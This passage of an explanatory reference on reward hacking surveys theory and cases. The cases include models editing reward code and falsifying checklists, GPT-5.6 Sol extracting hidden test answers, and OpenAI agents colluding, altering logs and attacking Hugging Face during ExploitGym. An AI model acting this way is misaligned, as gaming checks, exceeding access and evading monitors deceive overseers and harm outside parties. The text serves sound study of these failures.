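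In another task, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, which were more negative for an English applicant than for an otherwise identical Welsh one. The MONA model did not learn this and scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

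The protection depends on the approval being a forecast. When the researchers instead calculated the approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result, the hidden signals returned. Although the agent could no longer coordinate with its future self, it could exploit the frozen copy.

The main drawback of MONA is that the agent cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. AlphaGo's "Move 37" in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, and an agent trained with MONA would probably not have played it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems and would rather increase monitoring of them.

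MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. If a step in the grid task covered the whole episode, the agent could block the camera and score twice within that step. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

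## Whether trained systems do interfere with their own scoring

The agents in the gridworlds tampered with their scoring because researchers had put a switch or a movable block where the agents would find it during training. Researchers disagree about whether systems trained for ordinary work will do the same, because they disagree about what reward does to a system while it learns.

### Two accounts of what reward does

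*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealised agent that has to infer its goal from its observations, and concludes that it has an incentive to intervene in how its reward is provided. Suppose the cleaning robot's reward is a number on a screen, read by a camera, and the number is high when the office is clean. The robot's observations fit two hypotheses: people want a clean office, or they want the camera to read a high number. More cleaning cannot distinguish these, because the number rises as the office gets cleaner. The robot could instead hold a card with a high number in front of the camera while the office is dirty. It would then receive a high reward, which supports the second hypothesis. No result can count against that hypothesis, because every reward the robot receives comes through the camera.

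According to the published abstract, the conclusion holds only "given a few assumptions". One of these, according to a summary in Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any game that can be won. Here, the weaker side is the people guarding the reward. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen asks whether researchers could design agents to which the assumptions do not apply.

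The argument also assumes an agent that treats reward as evidence about its goal and then pursues that goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) denies that training normally produces such an agent. He describes reward as arriving after an action and making the processing behind that action more likely to recur. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is mostly processing rubbish and bins, so the press strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but training has not yet strengthened any tendency to seek it. A robot that aims for tidy rooms even has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

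Turner argues that training a system for high reward need not make it want high reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. The CoinRun agents, for example, learned to run to the right because the coin had always been there. Turner's own example is evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who care about many other things.

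He accepts that training can reinforce tampering. If an agent hits the button by accident early in training, it will become more likely to hit it again, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effect. The gridworld results therefore do not settle the dispute, because those agents came across the switch while exploring, and on either account training would then teach them to use it.

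In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which do not plan with a model of the world. He also accepts that AIXI, the theoretical agent from the previous section, does maximise reward. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued against him that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The two sides may disagree partly because they have different agents in mind. A system that predicts future rewards and searches for the plan with the highest total is close to the one that Cohen and colleagues analyse.

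### What would favour each account

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. In a later post under his username, TurnTrout, he set out what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a system that, given a clear choice, chooses a higher reward signal over finishing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The system would have to pursue the signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function. It would also need to have learned this through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so.

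Strong evidence for Cohen and colleagues' argument would be a capable planner that interferes with its reward at the first opportunity, even though such interference was never rewarded in training. A capable planner that knew of a safe opportunity to interfere but kept doing its assigned task would be evidence against the argument. Weak systems that leave their reward alone are poor evidence either way, because the argument is about advanced agents.

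Most reported cases fall far short of either test. Turner complains that the 2016 paper used "reward hacking" both for pursuing the reward signal for its own sake and for finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test results into a program. He argues that nearly everything people have seen in language models is the second kind. His distinction is about motive, whereas this reference defines reward tampering by what the agent changes. A system that edited its scorer only because similar edits had worked before would therefore still be tampering.

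A model's written reasoning is limited evidence of whether it seeks reward for its own sake. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a way of talking about AI from its training text. It may also be treating reward as a means to something else.

In 2022 Turner argued that a system would acquire other goals before it learned anything about reward. He has since given up this argument, because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. He now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did then, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously.

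### The "Subterfuge" experiments

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested whether training on mild forms of gaming can lead a language model to tamper with its reward. Its models had been trained for helpfulness but not for harmlessness or honesty. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter et al., 2024) rebuilt the earlier paper's series of five tasks with small changes and ran it on models that had ordinary safety training.

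The first task rewards a model for agreeing with a user's philosophical views, and the second rewards it for flattery. In both, the model exploits the scorer as written. In the third and fourth, the model can score well only by marking unfinished work as done on a checklist, which falsifies an input to the score. In the fifth, the model can edit the code that computes its reward. Researchers train the model on the earlier tasks and use the fifth only as a test.

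Turner puts the rate of reward-function edits in the experiment by Denison and colleagues at 8 in 33,000 trials, or about one in 4,000. He takes this as support for his view, since the reward function was plainly broken and the model still almost never edited it. The rate is far below his 70%, but the model may seldom have noticed the opportunity, in which case the low rate is weak evidence of what it would have preferred.

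McKee-Reid and colleagues first tested the models on the tasks without further training. After a low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward, was told to reflect on how it could do better, and tried again with its earlier attempts still in context. On the fourth task, gpt-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts without reflection, but did so in 2% of 512 sequences with it. For gpt-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%, and the more capable models falsified the checklist more often and in fewer attempts. The exact rates for the two o1 models are rough because each had only 32 sequences, but the small sample does not explain so large a jump. Reflection alone never led gpt-4o or gpt-4o-mini to edit the reward function.

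In the second experiment, the researchers trained gpt-4o-mini by expert iteration, which generates many attempts, keeps those that score above a threshold and trains the model to imitate them. They compared ordinary single attempts with attempts that followed reflection, using the same budget of output text for both, and ran each version three times. In two of the three runs with reflection, the trained model edited its reward function at test time on a first attempt, without reflection, though very rarely. In one transcript, the model wrote that it would change the function to "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score".

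Training on single attempts, the control condition, produced no reward-function edits, but this result comes from only one of three runs. The other two ended early because they yielded fewer than ten successful examples to train on, and the researchers did not test those models on the later tasks.

In these experiments, safety training did not stop capable models from falsifying a record once they had a low score and a prompt to improve it. But the experiments are a poor test of Turner's claim. Honest work could not earn a high score on any of the tasks, so the models never had to choose between the task and the reward, and the reflection prompt directed them to the reward. McKee-Reid and colleagues also point out that every example they kept for training contained gaming, while such examples would probably be a small fraction of realistic training. Some models also misread the situation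 and tried to finish the checklist after the prompt had stated that it was too late.

### Cheating on tests of ability

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has found cheating on tasks that were not designed to reward it. It uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about one task's hidden tests and, in another task, extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR does not describe the model as altering the scorer in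 either case.

The estimated horizon depends on what one does with those attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the tasks it cheated on are excluded. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon by the first measure but within it by the other two.

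None of the three rules measures how often the model would have succeeded without cheating, which is what METR wanted to know. A model that takes a shortcut might have managed the task anyway. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit was more than five working years.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that, by the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It relied on evidence from outside the test, namely other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

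METR notes that the cheating rate can change with the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, so it is not a fixed property of the model. METR also found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so overt, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. If a later model cheated much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, so a lower rate alone would not show that the problem had improved. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

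### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability called ExploitGym. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an automated analysis classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

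OpenAI's technical report on the incident emphasizes the agents' attempts to cheat by finding solutions, whereas METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The classifications show that most agents had both interests, and METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

The reports also disagree on whether any agent changed the evidence a scorer might use. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found that some agents did change the record of their own behaviour, with altered outputs in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The changes were all small and obvious tests, and METR saw no agent use this ability to pass a task.

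Unlike a training reward, however, an evaluation score does not change the parameters of the system that earned it unless developers later train on the results. A pass in ExploitGym could not reinforce the agents' behavior in this way. Their behavior came from earlier training, the instructions, or messages from other agents.

The agents directed much of their effort at a grader that did not exist. They had concluded from the paper describing the benchmark that a grader would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each answer. METR's understanding is that OpenAI used no such check and that the agents could have passed with answers they had already worked out. Past reward from that grader therefore cannot explain the behaviour. The agents inferred how they would be scored and planned around that inference, which is part of what Cohen and colleagues describe. But a system trained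 on many tasks to get its work past graders might do the same without valuing the score for its own sake.

Other behaviour is hard to explain as an agent maximising its own score. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts, to send information to other agents. Many of these agents believed that they were already disqualified and had little to lose. But agents also often shared discoveries when doing so brought them no evident benefit. This may be because OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool for dividing up work. OpenAI believes that the habit of using improvised channels grew out of this training.

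### What OpenAI says about training

OpenAI used the written reasoning of the models involved to search their training for similar behaviour. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward. In another, the instructions required a social media post to carry a particular time, which the interface did not let the agent set. The agent gained more control of the system than it was supposed to have, changed the time and was also rewarded.

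In both cases the scorer worked as written, since the copied library was correct and the post showed the right time, but the reward did not measure how the agent got those results. This is the cleaning robot's partial observability at a much larger scale. It also brought the agents closer to tampering, because the skills for working around a missing button are also useful for reaching a scorer. OpenAI reports that the rate of this out-of-bounds probing rose during one of the runs.

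Tasks that could not be done as intended seem to have mattered a good deal. In the earliest episode OpenAI describes, from May, an agent in training needed files from the internet but had no access to it. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason also joined the board more often. OpenAI says it tries to repair broken training tasks but, at the scale of its runs, cannot ensure that every problem has an intended solution.

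This history fits Turner's account fairly well. Agents received reward for going out of bounds when they were stuck, and later agents kept doing it. None of this requires the agents to value reward itself. That should not reassure designers much, because a system that has only acquired the habit can do the same damage.

The behaviour also depends on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get. A strong, general drive towards reward should not weaken so much when the instructions change, unless the instructions also change what the model expects the grader to accept.

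OpenAI's evidence on training is observational. Cheating became more common after it earned reward, but the models were also changing in other ways, including in their ability to find exploits. Some had also trained while an earlier message board was in use. To isolate the effect of the rewarded exploits, OpenAI would have to train a second copy without them and give both copies the same impossible tasks. Its report describes no such comparison.

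## Whether these causes make specification intrinsically hard

OpenAI's trouble in repairing every broken training task is a limit of time and staff, and a company with fewer tasks could do better. To call specification intrinsically hard is to claim more, because the difficulty would then remain for any designer with any budget. The phrase can stand for three different claims:

- No correct objective exists, because no reward function of the permitted kind expresses what the designer wants.
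- A correct objective exists, but nobody can feasibly find it or compute it.
- Designers can repair each fault they find, but every repair leaves further gaps.

If no correct objective exists for a task, designers have to give up on reward functions for that task. If one exists but designers can't reach it, better information about what people want would bring them closer to it. If the objective will always need repairs, designers can still have a good system, but they have to keep checking it for as long as it runs.

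### The argument step by step

The argument for hardness usually runs like this:

1. What people want from a system depends on more features of the world than anyone can list or measure.
2. The implemented reward function therefore leaves something out or gives it the wrong weight.
3. Some change in behaviour then raises the reward and lowers the intended value.
4. Training finds such a change, and the loss is large enough to matter.
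5. After a repair, the same reasoning applies to the new reward function.

Partial observability, feedback and embedding are reasons to accept the first two steps. A theorem shows that some harmful change nearly always exists, but proofs that the loss is large need further assumptions about how neglected features trade off against rewarded ones. Nobody has proved in general that every repair leaves another gap.

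### Rankings that no reward function can express

For some tasks no correct objective exists, at least if the reward function has to be Markov, meaning that each reward depends only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (David Abel and colleagues, 2021) showed that such functions cannot express every ranking of policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes an environment with two states and two actions, which allows four deterministic policies. Markov reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of these policies.

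We can picture the two states as rooms A and B. The robot starts in either room with equal probability and chooses at every step which room to be in next. Each reward counts half as much as one received a step earlier. Suppose the designer wants people to know where to find the robot. "Always go to A" and "always go to B" are then both good policies, while "stay where you are" and "switch rooms at every step" are both bad. If $J$ is a policy's average total reward, every Markov reward function gives

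$$J_A + J_B = \tfrac{3}{2} J_{\text{stay}} + \tfrac{1}{2} J_{\text{switch}}.$$

If both good policies scored higher than both bad ones, the left side would have to exceed the right side, so no Markov reward function ranks them correctly.

Letting the reward depend on the whole history only partly solves the problem. A reward for changing rooms exactly once ranks these four policies correctly, but a robot with a memory could earn the most reward by leaving its starting room once and never returning, which leaves people guessing. Over the two possible starts, this policy and "stay where you are" together produce the same four histories as the two good policies, so no reward based on single histories can rank both good policies above both of these. The designer wants consistency between runs, which a reward that scores each run separately cannot capture.

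This limit matters less if the designer only needs one good policy. A reward of 1 for choosing room A makes "always go to A" the best policy. As Skalse and colleagues note, earlier work by Leike and others shows that any desired behaviour is optimal under some reward function. For goals that the agent observes only in part, the belief-based construction described earlier also gives an equivalent reward, provided the designer can score every state. When people's preferences change, there may be no objective that everyone accepts, but that is a moral disagreement, not a limit on what reward functions can express. So a correct objective exists for most tasks, and the difficulty is finding it.

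### How close a proxy has to be

A designer who cannot find the correct reward function might hope for a simpler one that never misleads. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy and a true reward function are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. In that case, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. A tie under one of the functions does not count as an opposite ranking.

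In their example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for a clean attic than for a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because whenever it gives one set of clean rooms a higher reward than another, that set contains at least as many rooms.

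This safety disappears if the robot can vary its behaviour at random. Cleaning only the attic every day has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on half the days has a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 1.5. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher.

The main theorem extends this to every environment with finitely many states and actions. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) states it, if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set of policies are equivalent. An open set that contains a policy also contains all policies with slightly different action probabilities. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies identically.

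The reason is geometric. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state times the discounted number of times the policy takes it there. Each reward function therefore has a direction, in the space of these visit counts, in which value rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises value under one and lowers it under the other. Any open set of policies contains policies at both ends of such a step. Considering only policies with nearly maximal reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not remove this conflict, because both sets contain open sets.

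The theorem guarantees a disagreement but sets no minimum size for it. Suppose the proxy assigns a clean kitchen a value of 0.99 instead of 1. It is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic on 99.5% of days above cleaning the kitchen every day. The true loss from that mistake is 0.005, and a robot that maximises this proxy correctly cleans all three rooms. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". The definition also covers behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value, such as their example of a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. Such cases are mostly harmless because training is unlikely to find them.

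The result for finite sets of policies is more hopeful. Skalse and colleagues stated that a non-trivial, non-equivalent and unhackable proxy exists for any reward function and any finite set containing two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do, so a proxy can only rank the policies correctly, reverse their order or rank them equally.

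The proxy that ignores the kitchen is the kind the corrected theorem guarantees, since the robot has only eight deterministic policies. But such proxies are of little practical use. In a blog post summarising the 2022 paper *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse explains that they exist essentially because one can change the true reward function very slightly without reversing any of a finite number of comparisons. To build a proxy that way, a designer would already need the true reward function. Language models also sample their words at random, so the policies that training can reach do not form a small finite set.

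Laidlaw and colleagues use a weaker standard, which requires only that optimising a proxy not leave the true reward below a reference policy's. The proxy that slightly undervalues the kitchen meets this standard for any reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the reward functions its method produces are not hackable in this sense. Optimising them may still give a result far from the best possible.

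Small errors in a proxy also do limited damage if they are small everywhere. If a proxy is never wrong by more than 0.01 per step and a task lasts 10 steps, its total for any policy is off by at most 0.1. The policy with the highest proxy total therefore has a true total at most 0.2 below that of the best policy.

Errors in a model of the world, on which belief-based rewards depend, obey a similar rule. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that slightly wrong models are nearly always exploitable in the strict sense, and then calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, let $\delta$ be the largest error in the probability the model gives to any event one step ahead. Model and reality can then never disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in each direction as long as the effective planning horizon is at most

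$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps, so planning safely ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

These guarantees depend on knowing the proxy's largest error across all cases. Designers can usually check only ordinary cases, but when errors are heavy-tailed, the largest ones occur in rare cases. The theorems show that a proxy need not be perfect, but designers still have to show that it is good enough.

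### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an objective that includes only some of the things people care about, to show that the loss can be large. In the model, the world has several attributes, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point a robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

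Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

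| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because revenue and engagement start low. It then takes resources from the two attributes the proxy omits until nothing is left of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

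They also prove that true utility can fall below any chosen level if two further conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the floor at zero limits the damage, and the final utility is only 12% below its starting value. Omitting an attribute is therefore most dangerous when nothing limits how far it can fall.

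Their proof applies to a fixed objective. The outlook is better if a person can keep changing it. The relevant quantity is an attribute's sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of the limited resource spent on it. At the start of the example, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for the other two, so the proxy includes the right attributes. Partway through, all four sensitivities equal 0.1, and someone who stops the system there gets the best possible result.

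A series of incomplete objectives can succeed even if each one alone would eventually fail. In general, a person can steadily improve outcomes by regularly rewriting the proxy to mention whichever attributes currently matter most, provided the robot does not waste resources, change the world faster than the person can respond, or obstruct the rewrites. If the robot can also keep every unmentioned attribute constant, and standard assumptions about diminishing returns hold, updates that each mention the most and the least sensitive attribute lead to the best possible state.

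Regularly updating the objective reduces how much designers have to specify at once, but they still need to know how much each attribute currently matters, including ones as hard to measure as community well-being. Holding unmentioned attributes constant is also difficult for a robot that does not know what they are.

### Neglect of what nobody measures

Economists study the same problem in employment contracts. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom found that when workers have several tasks, paying them for the measurable ones draws effort away from the others. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this model to AI systems and conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

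In their model, a system divides a limited budget of effort among several qualities of its work, such as accuracy and clarity. The designer gives quality $i$ a weight $w_i$, and the evaluation rewards only some qualities, with weights $r_i$. The system behaves as if its own weights were

$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i \;\;\text{(measured)}, \qquad \tilde{w}_i = (1-\lambda) w_i \;\;\text{(unmeasured)}.$$

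The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the evaluation signal influences the system's behaviour. The remaining influence comes from the designer's goals, which the system has absorbed in training. Unmeasured qualities lose weight relative to measured ones, so if extra effort on any quality brings diminishing returns, the system puts too little effort into the unmeasured ones.

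Take two qualities that the designer values equally, each with output $\sqrt{e}$ for effort $e$, and a total budget of 1. The evaluation measures one of them, with a reward weight of 1. The best split is half and half, with a total value of $2\sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.41$. The system's weights are 1 and $1-\lambda$, and with square-root output it divides effort in proportion to the squares of its weights:

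| Pull of the evaluation, $\lambda$ | Effort on measured quality | Effort on unmeasured quality | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 23% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 29% |

Some distortion is certain for any $\lambda$ above 0, but the harm ranges from negligible to severe. A moderate $\lambda$ does little harm because the first units of effort on the neglected quality are the most productive, and the system still supplies some of them. The theorem also assumes that the evaluation influences the system and ignores some quality, so it cannot show that designers are unable to avoid either condition.

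Wang and Huang consider the objection that one overall judgement could cover every quality. They reply that a single score gives the system only one dimension of feedback and so loses most of the information. But the designer's objective in their own model is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and a score equal to that sum would produce the ideal split of effort. Combining many criteria into one score therefore does harm only if the score omits some or weights them wrongly.

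The model also assumes that qualities compete for effort and that each is produced separately, which is often untrue. For example, working out why a program fails can make it both more correct and clearer. Suppose half of the effort spent on the measured quality also counts towards the unmeasured one. With effort $e$ on the measured quality, the outputs are $\sqrt{e}$ and $\sqrt{1 - e/2}$, and their sum is largest at $e = 1$. The designer then wants all the effort on the measured quality, and the system puts it there whatever the value of $\lambda$. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken the distortion but maintain that it persists as long as some unmeasured quality is only imperfectly linked to the measured ones. In this example, however, there is no distortion even though the link is imperfect.

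Improving one feature can also damage another. For example, an agent can raise its measured performance by discarding error messages, which makes its logs less accurate. The model covers only neglect, not active damage of this kind, so real losses can also be larger than it predicts.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as systems gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities to check, and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Designers who can check five qualities per tool would cover 91% of the 55 but only 10% of the 5,050. This part of the argument is sound if their count of interactions is realistic.

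Distortion need not grow as coverage falls, although they conclude that it must. The example above can be extended to many equally valued qualities, with a reward weight of 1 on each measured one. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 5% when the evaluation measures half of the qualities, 3.5% when it measures a tenth and 0.5% when it measures a hundredth. When few qualities are measured, they receive only a small part of the effort, and the system spreads the rest according to the goals it has absorbed. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the losses at the same three levels of coverage are 23%, 42% and about 23%. Low coverage is most harmful when the evaluation dominates the system's behaviour and still covers enough qualities to draw most of its effort.

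### Whether careful designers could close the gaps

These models start from an incomplete objective. A sceptic could object that careful designers would write a complete one, at least where success is easy to check. Programming seems to be one such case, because an evaluator can run the code.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects, with tests that check whether a solution works. Software developers had already screened the problems for unfair tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. The share among the other 362 is unknown but probably lower, since problems that good models repeatedly fail are more likely to have faulty tests. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming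 problems, also found many faulty tests.

Each faulty test is an ordinary mistake that a reviewer can correct, such as requiring a function name that the problem description never mentions. But such faults survived a screening meant to remove them, and many faulty tests turned up in a second benchmark too. One possible reason is that a test writer usually has one correct solution at hand and cannot easily foresee all the others. Carelessness alone is therefore a poor explanation, although more time and more reviewers would clearly have helped.

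The audits support the claim that good objectives take a lot of work to find, even for experts working on a task that computers can check. They do not show that such objectives are impossible to find, because the auditors identified the faults. A test that wrongly rejects solutions is not necessarily exploitable, but it becomes so when a model can guess or remember what it requires, and the auditors found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

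In a small enough world, a designer can completely close the gap between the specified objective and the intended one. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a robot on a five-by-five grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. A simple sensor counted the cells that did not look dirty. The robot could carry dirt to the bin, one piece at a time, or cover it with a rug, and the sensor gave the same reading either way. When trained on the sensor alone, the robot covered two pieces and delivered none.

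Osei then charged the robot for every piece it covered and for any piece it was still carrying at the end. Dirt can disappear from the sensor's view only if the robot has delivered it, covered it or picked it up without delivering it. Over any episode, therefore,

$$\text{gain in sensor count} = \text{pieces delivered} + \text{cost}.$$

With these penalties and 20 demonstrations of genuine cleaning to learn from, the robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces. Osei writes that the final policy also abandoned no dirt, but since the robot covered none, the reported penalty of 1 implies that it ended the episode holding one piece.

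This is a counterexample to the claim that every repair leaves further gaps. It works because the designer could list every way the sensor's count could differ from the number of pieces delivered. Subtracting the penalty from the count gives exactly that number, so anyone who can measure the penalty can already measure success. If the grid also had a cabinet that the robot could sweep dirt under, the equation would fail until the designer added another penalty. Osei tested only one layout and warns that the exact equation may not hold in less tidy environments.

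### Formal proof as a possible exception

Mathematical proof is the most promising candidate for complete evaluation among real tasks. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Wang and Huang accept that formal verification could cover every relevant quality, though they think this is unrealistic for AI systems in general. For someone who only wants to know whether a statement is true, a checker resembles the rules of Go, because it has access to the whole proof and its standards do not depend on what the system has produced before. It also helps with proofs that a human evaluator can read but is not competent to judge.

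However, the checker certifies only the statement someone has written down. Suppose a designer asks for a program that sorts lists and a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The designer can exclude it by requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. A program that tries every ordering until it finds the right one still qualifies, although for 20 items it could take 77 years at a billion orderings a second. A limit on running time can exclude that program too.

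Sorting has a short list of requirements that designers can reuse. Nobody has a comparable list for a helpful answer or a fair news feed. Formal proof therefore avoids most of the difficulty when the goal is already mathematical. For other goals, the difficulty shifts from checking the work to writing the statement to be proved. The proof checker also has to run on a computer, so an agent that can alter that computer could still tamper with the result.

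### Learning the objective from people

If people cannot write down what they want, a system might learn it from them. Reward modelling, the method behind RLHF, trains a model on people's judgements of the system's behaviour. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2017, treats a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. If a cleaning robot's designer wrote its reward for an office without carpets, the robot would treat the value of mopping a carpet as unknown and could avoid it. In an assistance game, the person and the system share one objective, but only the person knows what it is, so the system has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction.

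These methods address part of the argument for hardness, because the system no longer treats an incomplete reward function as final. But they all need a model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that such a model cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

A person can be modelled by a reward function $R$, which contains what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns it into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer who knows the behaviour perfectly can conclude only that $p(R)$ equals that behaviour. Suppose an office worker leaves cups on the desk every evening. The worker may want a tidy desk and keep forgetting, or may like having the cups there. The worker may also have no preferences and act purely from habit, or may want a tidy desk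 and reliably do the opposite of what would achieve it. Further observation cannot distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour.

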